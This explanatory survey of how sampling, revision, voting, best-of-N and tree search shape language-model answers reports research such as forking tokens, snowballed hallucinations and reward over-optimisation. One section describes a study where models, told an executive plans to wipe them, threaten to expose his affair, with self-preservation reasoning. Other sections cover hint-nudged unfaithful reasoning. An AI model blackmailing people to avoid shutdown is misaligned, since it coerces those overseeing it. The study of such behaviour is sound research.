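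Any second attempt helps partly because it is another draw. If the model in the prime-number example says "Yes" after reasoning and a test rejects the answer, starting again gives "No" with probability 0.67. A fair evaluation of revision would therefore compare revised answers with fresh ones that use the same signal and a similar number of tokens.

Training can make a model better at revising its answers even when it gets no outside feedback during use. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt mathematics problems twice. Between attempts, the model received only a general instruction to look for errors. Training first rewarded good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's. It then added a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a correct one. The figures are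 percentages of all problems in the MATH test.

| | First attempt correct | Wrong, then repaired | Correct, then spoiled | Second attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
| Trained to revise | 60.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 64.4 |

Training improved revision mostly by teaching the model when to leave an answer alone. The trained model corrected only slightly more wrong answers than the original did, but it almost stopped changing correct answers to wrong ones.

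Current reasoning models do much of their revising in the chain of thought, before the user sees the answer, and the same balance applies there. Gema and colleagues studied models solving logic puzzles that required combining many clues. In their shortest solutions, the models worked through the clues in order, while in their longest they kept testing new possibilities and reopening sound deductions.

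## How single words and steps decide the rest of an output

A language model predicts each token from the text before it and cannot remove a token once it is in the context, so a chance choice early in a reply can settle how the reply ends. This is known as path dependence. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a story that begins "Billy woke up in a", which continues very differently if the next word is "spaceship" rather than "hotel".

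Reasoning works the same way. In the prime-number example, the chance that a reasoned reply ends with "No" starts at 0.67, then rises to 0.98 if the model finds the factors or falls to 0.12 if it stops after six small divisors. The chance at any point is the average of the chances after each possible continuation, weighted by how likely that continuation is. A token can therefore shift the outcome greatly only if there was a substantial chance of a different token. If its probability was q, it can raise or lower the chance of any answer by at most 1 − q, which is one percentage point for a token with a probability of 0.99.

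### Resampling from every position

Bigelow and colleagues use the term *forking token* for a token whose replacement by another likely one would greatly change the outcome. They looked for such tokens in the outputs of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, by resampling from every position:

1. GPT-3.5 answers a question once with greedy decoding. This response is the base path.
2. At each position, a program lists up to ten tokens that had at least a 5 per cent chance of coming next.
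3. GPT-3.5 writes 30 continuations from each of those tokens.
4. A second model extracts the final answer from every continuation, and the program combines the answers, weighted by probability, into an answer distribution for that position.

To find abrupt changes, the researchers measured how far the distribution at each position had moved from the one at the start, then fitted straight lines to these distances, with and without breaks. They counted a change if at least one break was more than nine times as probable as no breaks. Analysing one response took about a million tokens and cost about $2, so they used only around 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

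In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, continuations most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At the 34th token the model wrote "Mia", the beginning of "Mia Sara", and almost every continuation from there ended with the wrong actress. If the token had been "Robin", the outcome would have been different. The model's confidence in its answer was nearly 100 per cent at the last token but about 40 per cent at the first.

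Some forks occurred at tokens less obviously important than a name. In a GSM8K word problem, the most frequent answer at the start of the response was 21, which is correct. After the base path reached the words "weekly consumption", the most frequent answer was $3,528 if an opening parenthesis came next and $504 if "by" came next.

The table gives the share of base paths with at least one abrupt change. The last column gives the estimated chance that ordinary sampling would finish the response without drawing a token that leads to a very different answer distribution. For a question with two possible answers, "very different" means a shift from 50–50 to about 92–8.

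| Task | Responses with an abrupt change | Chance of avoiding every major fork |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Multiple-choice word problems (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that chain facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Stories with one of two set endings | 7% | 0.27 |

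The two measures can disagree because tokens that greedy decoding passed over can lead to a different answer, and their small probabilities add up over a whole response. In the coin problems, no base path changed abruptly, yet sampling would have avoided every major fork only a fifth of the time.

### Forks and noise

With 30 continuations, the estimated frequency of an answer that occurs half the time has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so some apparent forks could be noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with far more samples. They generated 1.77 billion tokens with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model of the same size on 100 MMLU questions.

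With hundreds of samples at each position, most of the small fluctuations disappeared. The answer distribution stayed level or drifted slowly for long stretches, then changed sharply at a few points. The remaining noise halved each time the number of samples quadrupled, as expected from chance alone. At least in these two models, then, the sharp forks are real, but most tokens change the likely answer little. The forks are also easy to miss, and the researchers effectively skipped over them when they resampled Llama only at every 16th token.

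A model's uncertainty about the next token isn't enough to identify a fork. In an example from *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, a 2025 paper on training models to reason, a model is unsure whether to write "company" or "company's", but the choice makes no difference to the answer. The paper therefore uses resampling to check whether each candidate token affects what follows. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses the model's confidence to choose branching points, as some power samplers do. It found that on contest mathematics these points were mostly variables, digits and operators. In the AIME 2024 problems, 83 per cent of them fell in the middle of a key step or right after one.

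### Defending an early mistake

An early mistake does more damage if the model goes on to justify it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each model began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time, before working through the question, and always followed a wrong answer with an explanation.

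When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is prime, it wrongly said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677. (The product is 9,685.) When they asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no. Across three sets of questions, GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent of its own false claims when shown them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent. The researchers call these claims snowballed hallucinations, because the model produces them to stay consistent with an earlier error.

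The percentages may overstate what the models knew, because a model that tends to deny that any large number is divisible by 13 would also pass the check. The senator questions give stronger evidence. GPT-4 claimed that John P. Hale had attended the University of Pennsylvania, then correctly named Bowdoin when asked about him separately. The models' low accuracy on the original questions, 17 per cent for GPT-4 and 40 per cent for ChatGPT, is not a reliable measure of their general ability. Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that tended to give the other answer would fail nearly all of them.

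Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the errors by delaying the "Yes" or "No". Snowballing still occurred, and in about 95 per cent of the remaining errors, the reasoning contained a false claim that the model rejected when asked about it separately. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on wrong solutions followed by corrections, to teach them to backtrack.

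Many models now backtrack, but the mistake stays in the context. The model adds a correction, such as "Wait, 7 × 514 is 3,598", and continues from both the false claim and the correction. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models recover from errors inserted into their reasoning, using models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. Every model sometimes recovered without being told of the error, including models not advertised as able to correct themselves. However, all except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

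Errors at the start of a model's reasoning are particularly harmful. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that the first reasoning step had a disproportionate influence on the final answer in the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, even though these models can backtrack. When the researchers used a trained scorer to keep only good first steps, they reduced the computation needed for generation by up to 70 per cent without losing accuracy. This suggests that later steps do not reliably repair early errors.

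A model can also change its answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons through repeated internal steps instead of text. In 32 per cent of cases, its leading answer stayed the same for at least three steps, then changed to another that lasted. Accuracy was 34 per cent higher in these cases than in the rest. The discarded answer was usually the wrong option that most resembled the question, which suggests that the model was correcting a superficial first guess.

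### Cutting a chain of thought at a sentence

Resampling can also test whether a reason a model writes down affects what it does. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) cut a chain of thought just before a chosen sentence and had the model write the rest 100 times. They then compared the outcomes when the new text began with a sentence similar to the original and when it began with a different one. A large difference means the sentence influenced the outcome.

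They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a company's AI assistant, Alex, reads the staff's email. Alex learns that Kyle Johnson, an executive, is having an affair and plans to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair. Their reasoning often contains sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which look like the motive.

Removing a sentence once may not remove the idea, because the model can express it again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore measured each sentence's *resilience*. A program resamples from the sentence and searches the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, the program resamples again from there. The resilience score is the number of rounds before the idea stops reappearing. To measure a sentence's effect, the researchers used only continuations in which its content never came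 back.

The four models they tested were two Qwen models, a Llama-based Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1. In all four, self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience of any category, disappearing after about one to four rounds. They also had almost no effect on the outcome. The measure of effect was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical,

D(p ‖ q) = sum over outcomes k of pₖ × ln(pₖ / qₖ),

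and for self-preservation sentences it was about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail and its alternative were equally likely, that would correspond to a shift from 50 per cent to between 52 and 54. Sentences that set out a plan, such as an email threatening Kyle with exposure, had a larger effect. Before the researchers excluded continuations in which the idea returned, all the categories had looked about equally important.

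The researchers selected 20 chains of thought per model because they ended in blackmail, so the result applies only to such responses. It doesn't show how often the models blackmail anyone, or whether self-preservation sentences would matter in responses that took another course. Every continuation also started from the same prompt, which told Alex to consider what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals. If a motive came from that prompt, removing the sentences that expressed it would not remove the motive. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't claim to have ruled out self-preservation inside the models. It is good evidence against the narrower claim that writing self-preservation sentences pushed the models into blackmail.

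They also tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or proposed alternatives. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other responses changed the rate of blackmail very little, and models often ignored them and returned to their previous plan. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. A test that edits reasoning by hand can therefore underestimate how much the reasoning matters.

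### Influences that the reasoning never mentions

A chain of thought can also be influenced by something it doesn't mention. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. They selected 40 questions on which the model gave that answer more often with the hint, by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

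They then copied the beginning of each chain into a prompt with no hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, so there was no single false step for a reader to find.

Some rise in the likelihood of reaching the hinted answer was inevitable, because every chain had been selected for ending there. A chain selected for reaching B without a hint would also become more likely to reach B as it went on. The gradualness of the rise is more informative, and so is the drop in the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction. Across all the responses to these questions, it appeared 30 per cent less often when the prompt contained a hint. Macar and colleagues describe this as nudged reasoning, in which a hidden influence biases many small choices about what to recall and whether to reconsider.

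Hiring decisions provide an example without a planted hint. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an information technology job, running each prompt 100 times. They selected eight prompts that produced mixed answers, with an average of 46.3 per cent "yes". At that rate, two runs of the same prompt disagree about half the time. Since the researchers chose these prompts for their variability, the figure doesn't show how often the model's hiring decisions vary in general.

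Resampling from each sentence showed that remarks about the applicant being overqualified pushed the decision strongly towards "no". Information unrelated to the job, such as being bilingual, often did the same. The researchers also varied the names to suggest different ethnicities and genders. Sentences that favored an interview tended to appear more often for Black women than for White men with the same résumé, although the correlation was modest, at 0.25. On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5 per cent of the gap in decisions between the two groups. Such a bias almost never appears explicitly in the reasoning, but taking many samples can show how it works.

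### Answers that settle early

To measure when reasoning models settle on an answer, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, stopped three open models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer at once. Confidence in the answer usually rose in one large step. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The researchers call the sentence that causes this rise the *commitment boundary*, and it often came well before the end of the reasoning. Gemma 4 reached it after only 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent.

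To test whether the later text mattered, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems and had it answer again.

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the conclusion that later reasoning does little. When the researchers changed text before the boundary, they cut off everything after it, so the model had no later text in which to correct the error. When they changed text after the boundary, the correct reasoning was still in the context. Changing half of the later numbers still altered the answer in 28 per cent of cases, so the later text could influence the model.

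In many of its solutions to MATH-500 problems, gpt-oss-20b was confident in a different answer before the boundary and then abandoned it, so the reasoning before the boundary was not just a slow approach to a fixed answer. These solutions were more than twice as long as those that went directly to the final answer.

Models' internal activity also provides evidence of early commitment. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues tested nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step, they used the model's final layer to convert its internal numbers into a probability for the correct answer. They counted the model as committed once this probability exceeded 0.3, then checked whether the text had stated the answer. The two measures agreed on only 61.9 per cent of steps. In 58.0 per cent of the mismatches, the probability had already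 passed the threshold while the written reasoning continued.

When Li and colleagues replaced the text of steps that fell only into this category, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Replacing neighboring or random steps lowered accuracy more. This supports their view that many such steps contribute nothing to the answer. But their signal tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model commits to a wrong one. A threshold of 0.3 is also low for deciding that a model has committed, although the agreement figures changed little at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5.

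How early a model settles on an answer depends partly on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal state. They compared these with another AI model that read only the reasoning text. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes could often predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the beginning, long before the text revealed them. On the harder GPQA questions, the probes started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the text became informative at almost the same rate.

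Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more than difficulty. They excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed many of the easy cases in which Boppana and colleagues saw the earliest commitment, so the two results may be compatible.

### When the written steps drive the answer

Resampling and early stopping detect different kinds of influence. Suppose a model multiplies two long numbers line by line and rarely makes a mistake. Nearly every continuation from the first line reaches the same product, so resampling finds no fork. But if the model had to answer after the first line, it would probably be wrong, because it needs the remaining lines to do the calculation. In the blackmail scenario, by contrast, a model could choose an action immediately, but a different sentence at the right point can change which action it chooses.

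A written step affects the answer if replacing it with another plausible step would change the answer distribution, or if the model couldn't reach the answer without it. A step doesn't affect the answer if the model would already give the same answer when stopped and would keep that answer whatever it wrote next. By this standard, what the model writes on a hard mathematics problem is usually real deliberation until the answer settles, but much of what it writes afterward is not. On an easy factual question, the answer may be settled before almost all of the chain of thought is written.

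The wording is only a weak guide to which kind of text a reader is seeing. Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations, backtracking and sudden realisations were about half as common per step when the probe was confident throughout. Scalena and colleagues found that hedging was frequent even after the commitment boundary.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers in *Reasoning Theater* show how similar the two kinds of reasoning can look. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90 per cent from the start and never changed. Asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, the model also went through the options, and the probe reached 90 per cent confidence in an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference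 between the two versions, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

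## Drawing several answers and searching among them

A randomly sampled token early in a reply can determine how the reply ends, so a program can often get a better answer by having the model write several replies and choosing among them. The program might count how often each answer appears, score the finished replies, or score unfinished replies and extend only the best. Counting and scoring can pick different answers from the same set of replies.

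### Voting on the final answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the simplest method, which many later papers call majority voting:

1. The model answers the same question many times at a temperature above zero, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each reply and ignores the reasoning.
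3. The program counts matching answers and returns the most common one.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40 per cent of the time. A majority of five replies is correct if at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

The vote is therefore less reliable than a single reply, but the chance that at least one of the five replies is correct is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92.

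| Chance that one reply is correct | Majority of 5 correct | Majority of 25 correct | At least one of 5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Voting strengthens whichever answer is most common, right or wrong. When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30 per cent of the time and whose wrong answers vary. If seven wrong answers each had a 10 per cent chance, a vote over enough samples would almost always pick the correct one.

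Wang and colleagues drew 40 replies per question and compared the most common answer with the answer from a single greedy reply. On the GSM8K word problems, the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, improved only from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent, as one would expect if its most common answer was seldom correct. Generating the replies takes 40 times as much computation. The method also needs software that can tell whether two answers match, so it doesn't directly apply to essays or most code.

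*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of votes, but this doesn't hold for every set of questions. Suppose a model answers a set of yes-or-no questions, and is right 90 per cent of the time on half of them and 40 per cent of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 65 per cent with one reply, 66 with three votes, 65 with five and 58 with twenty-five. The first few votes correct occasional errors on the easy questions, and later votes mostly make the wrong answer more likely to win on the hard ones. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues described this rise and fall in 2024.

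### The chance that any reply is correct

The 0.92 in the example is pass@5, the success rate of a program that could always recognise a correct reply. Researchers also call the average of pass@k over many problems *coverage*.

Suppose a model's true rate of correct replies is 0.4, and a researcher draws n = 20 replies and finds c = 8 correct. For k = 5, the unbiased formula given earlier, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), gives 0.949, while inserting the observed rate of 0.4 into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives 0.922. The simpler method happens to be exact here because the observed rate equals the true one. The number of correct replies varies from one set of 20 to the next, and over many sets the unbiased formula averages the true value of 0.922, while the simpler method averages 0.896.

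Coverage can keep rising for thousands of samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 replies per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02 per cent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with one attempt.

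Repeated attempts with a cheap model can also cost less than one attempt with an expensive one. Brown and colleagues compared three models on SWE-bench Lite at 2024 prices, giving each the same software to navigate and edit the code.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

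The comparison favors repeated sampling because an issue counts as solved if any attempt passes the tests that define success. A developer fixing a new bug may not have such tests and would then need another way to find the working attempt.

In mathematics, that difficulty removes most of the benefit. On 128 competition problems from the MATH test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 samples to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the correct answers by majority vote, with a reward model (a network trained to score replies), and with a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. A correct answer that appears in only five of 10,000 replies raises coverage, but a vote won't select it.

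As with Codex, differences in difficulty between problems limit how quickly coverage rises. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that the same Llama model has an average success rate of 27 per cent per attempt on this set. If every problem had that success rate, ten attempts at each would solve 96 per cent of them. The measured figure is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding Gemma-7B as a second model helps less than it would if the two models failed on different problems, because their success rates have a correlation of 0.80.

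### Scoring finished answers

Best-of-N uses a verifier instead of counting votes. The model writes N candidates, the verifier scores each, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. Unlike voting, this can return a correct answer that appears only once.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier on GSM8K, a set of math word problems they created for the purpose. They used a GPT-3 model to generate 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict the mark. For each new problem, the GPT-3 model generated 100 solutions and the verifier selected the one it scored highest. This improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times bigger.

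The verifier didn't need to be as large as the model that wrote the solutions. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that their verifiers often relied on coarse signs of quality instead of checking each solution thoroughly. The training labels were also flawed, because a solution with faulty reasoning counted as correct if it reached the right number.

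A verifier can instead accept or reject each candidate individually, as a unit test does, so the program can keep sampling until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes this from ranking because repeated sampling appears to have no natural stopping point. With a perfect checker, such as a program that verifies formal proofs, more attempts can only help.

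For current reasoning models, majority voting can still select correct answers more often than a much larger reward model does. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, drew 16 chains of thought per question from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over five sets of mathematics and science questions, the majority answer was correct 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for the answer chosen by a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model was trained mainly on shorter, simpler solutions, and Liao and colleagues suggest that it couldn't distinguish fluent wrong answers from right ones.

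They also stopped each chain at 16 evenly spaced points and had the model answer from each. These extra answers greatly improved pass@k, but majority-vote accuracy fell to 65.3 per cent because the early answers were often wrong. Keeping only the answers from the last four points raised it to 69.9 per cent, and drawing four answers from each of those points raised it to 71.3 per cent. Extra answers therefore helped the vote only when the early ones were excluded.

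### Searching unfinished answers

Best-of-N pays for every candidate in full, including those that go wrong in the first line. Tree search scores partial reasoning and spends its effort on the branches that look promising. A basic version works like this:

1. The model writes several possible next steps from the current text.
2. A scorer rates each partial text.
3. The program keeps the best few and discards the rest.
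4. The model extends the survivors, and the process repeats until the branches reach answers or the budget runs out.
5. The program picks one answer, by taking the best branch or by adding up the scores of all branches that agree.

This search resembles beam search, but it ranks by a separate judgment of quality instead of the text's probability. In the running example, a model that reasons about whether 3,599 is prime gives the correct "No" with probability 0.67. That probability would rise to 0.98 if the scorer always kept the line that uses 3,599 = 60² − 1, and fall to 0.12 if it gave a higher score to the tidy-looking line that stops after trying six small divisors. A search therefore depends heavily on its scorer, which has to rate a line of reasoning before the result is known.

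In *ThoughtProbe*, Wang and Xu (2025) scored continuations with a simple classifier trained to tell, from the model's internal state, whether it was reasoning step by step. In each of three rounds, their program tried ten continuations of each branch and kept the best three. It then added up the scores of the branches that led to each answer. They tested this method with Mistral-7B on GSM8K.

| Method | Accuracy |
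|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 11.9% |
| Majority voting | 17.1% |
| One answer with a prompt to think step by step | 26.2% |
| Tree of Thoughts, in which the model rates its own steps | 33.8% |
| Tree search with the classifier | 38.2% |

Voting may have done poorly because many of the replies contained no reasoning. Part of the search's advantage probably comes from finding replies that do contain it. Current models reason without that help, so the gain may not carry over to them. The search also missed most of the gain available to it, since the trees contained a correct answer for 85.4 per cent of the problems.

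Another kind of search follows one line of reasoning at a time and backs up when it fails. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write one complete step at a time. If the answer was wrong, the model identified the first bad step, and the program went back to just before that step and sampled a new continuation. They tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of questions. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the method raised accuracy by 20 to 40 per cent over an ordinary chain of thought. When the models had to detect their own wrong answers, the gain was smaller but still positive.

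### Parallel reasoning in products

Companies have built similar procedures into products, so a user may see one reply that draws on several hidden ones. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers in August 2025 and described it as exploring many ideas at once, then revising or combining them. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, released a month earlier, runs several agents on the same problem and has them compare results. In software engineering, Iyengar describes research systems such as R2E-Gym and CodeMonkeys that make many complete attempts at a repair, then choose among them using model-written tests or a verifier that evaluates the code without running it.

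Neither Google nor xAI has explained in detail how its product reaches the final reply, and the method affects which replies are possible. Voting and best-of-N can only return an answer that at least one candidate contains. If a model instead reads all the drafts and writes a new reply, that reply is a fresh sample with the drafts as context. It may combine a correct first half from one draft with a correct second half from another, or it may repeat a mistake that four drafts share even though a fifth avoids it.

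### Wrong answers that pass

Most verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers, and this puts a ceiling on what repeated sampling can achieve. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a program that chooses at random among the accepted candidates. Suppose each candidate is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts a correct one with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. The chance that a candidate passes is then s = τp + f(1 − p), and the chance of returning a correct answer from N candidates is

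(τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The first part is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. The part in the second bracket is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as N grows.

Suppose the model is right 40 per cent of the time, and a verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct solutions and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Using the verifier to choose among five candidates gives the correct answer with probability 0.72, and drawing more candidates cannot raise this above 0.75. On a harder question, where the model is right 1 per cent of the time, the limit is about 0.04. With 500 attempts at that question, at least one is almost certainly correct, but 96 per cent of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong.

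This problem is worst for weak models. Stroebl and colleagues used the ordinary tests from two sets of programming problems as verifiers, then checked the accepted programs against much more thorough tests. The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Several models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples, because too many of their accepted programs were faulty.

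Stopping early can therefore be better. Stroebl and colleagues added 1 point for each correct program and subtracted up to 8 for each faulty program that was accepted. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for faulty programs was large enough, the best number for some models was zero. The first few attempts solve most of the easy problems, so a problem still unsolved after ten attempts is probably hard, and the next program accepted for it is more likely to be wrong.

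Tests can also reject correct programs or give inconsistent results. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program. Of 122 programming problems from another set, 35 had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. Rejecting a correct answer does less harm than accepting a wrong one if the system can draw more samples. An inconsistent test is worse, since repeated sampling gives a faulty program more chances to pass by luck.

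Adding more judges doesn't reliably help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that for a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, at least six of eight language models acting as judges accepted the answer. Suppose that a third of wrong answers are plausible, and that a judge accepts a correct answer 95 per cent of the time, a plausible wrong answer 80 per cent of the time and any other wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. A single judge then accepts 30 per cent of all wrong answers. A majority of a great many judges accepts 33 per cent of them, along with all of the correct answers. The acceptance rate has risen proportionally more for wrong answers (11 per cent) than for correct ones (5 per cent), so an accepted answer is less likely to be right. Iyengar found this effect on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

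Iyengar tested rules for dividing a budget between generating candidate answers and checking them, using seven sets of problems. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 percentage points in some setting. A method that first measured the models and verifiers on a small set of problems with known answers came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, but a user with a new kind of problem may not have known answers to use.

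### Pushing a score too far

In Iyengar's formula, extra candidates stop helping but never do harm. They can do harm when the program returns the candidate with the highest score, because a larger set is more likely to contain one that the verifier badly overrates. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the verifier score it above any sound one. The program then returns a flawed candidate about 1 per cent of the time with 10 candidates, 63 per cent with 1,000, and over 99 per cent with 5,000.

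Cobbe and colleagues saw this kind of decline in 2021. Their verifier's results improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then got worse, which they attributed to incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines this *over-optimisation* as the point where a higher score from the imperfect scorer means lower true quality. Over-optimisation is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

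Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect precisely. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters define true quality. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, used those to pick the best of n replies, and checked the choices against the large model. True quality rose and then fell, following the curve

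R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

R is the gain over an unselected reply, and α and β depend on the scorer. d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected replies and the model's ordinary ones, so d measures how far selection has moved the output. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The decline is slow because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n. By the formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If quality peaked at 19 candidates, it would return to its starting level at about 8,100. Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak. When a larger model wrote the replies, selection improved them less, but quality peaked at almost the same point.

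Random errors in the scorer alone don't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality, the chosen reply is worse than its score suggests, but true quality still rises with n. For quality to fall, the scorer must make errors that are unusually large or that depend on the content, such as the overrated flaw in the example above.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection becomes stronger: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. If it rises and then falls, the best number of candidates is at the peak, but finding that number requires some measure of true quality.

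Remedies have helped only partly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reviews research in which using several reward models together reduced the problem without removing it. Another remedy, soft best-of-N, favors high-scoring candidates but doesn't always choose the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on systems that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time, and found a modest benefit. No single setting was best for both finishing the task and avoiding safety violations.

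### Whose judgment a selected answer expresses

A majority vote can reasonably be treated as the model's own considered answer, because the model writes every reply and the program only matches and counts them. Wang and colleagues call the method a "self-ensemble" of a single model. With enough replies, the vote returns the answer the model is most likely to give under its settings, and finding that answer requires no outside knowledge. If the answer is wrong, the mistake is also the model's.

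An external test is harder to treat this way. With a perfect checker, the model in the 40 per cent example would produce the correct answer in 92 per cent of sets of five, although it gives the opposite answer more often than not. Anyone who reported the selected answer as the model's view would then be reporting the answer it gives less often. The system as a whole relies on the checker to separate right answers from wrong ones.

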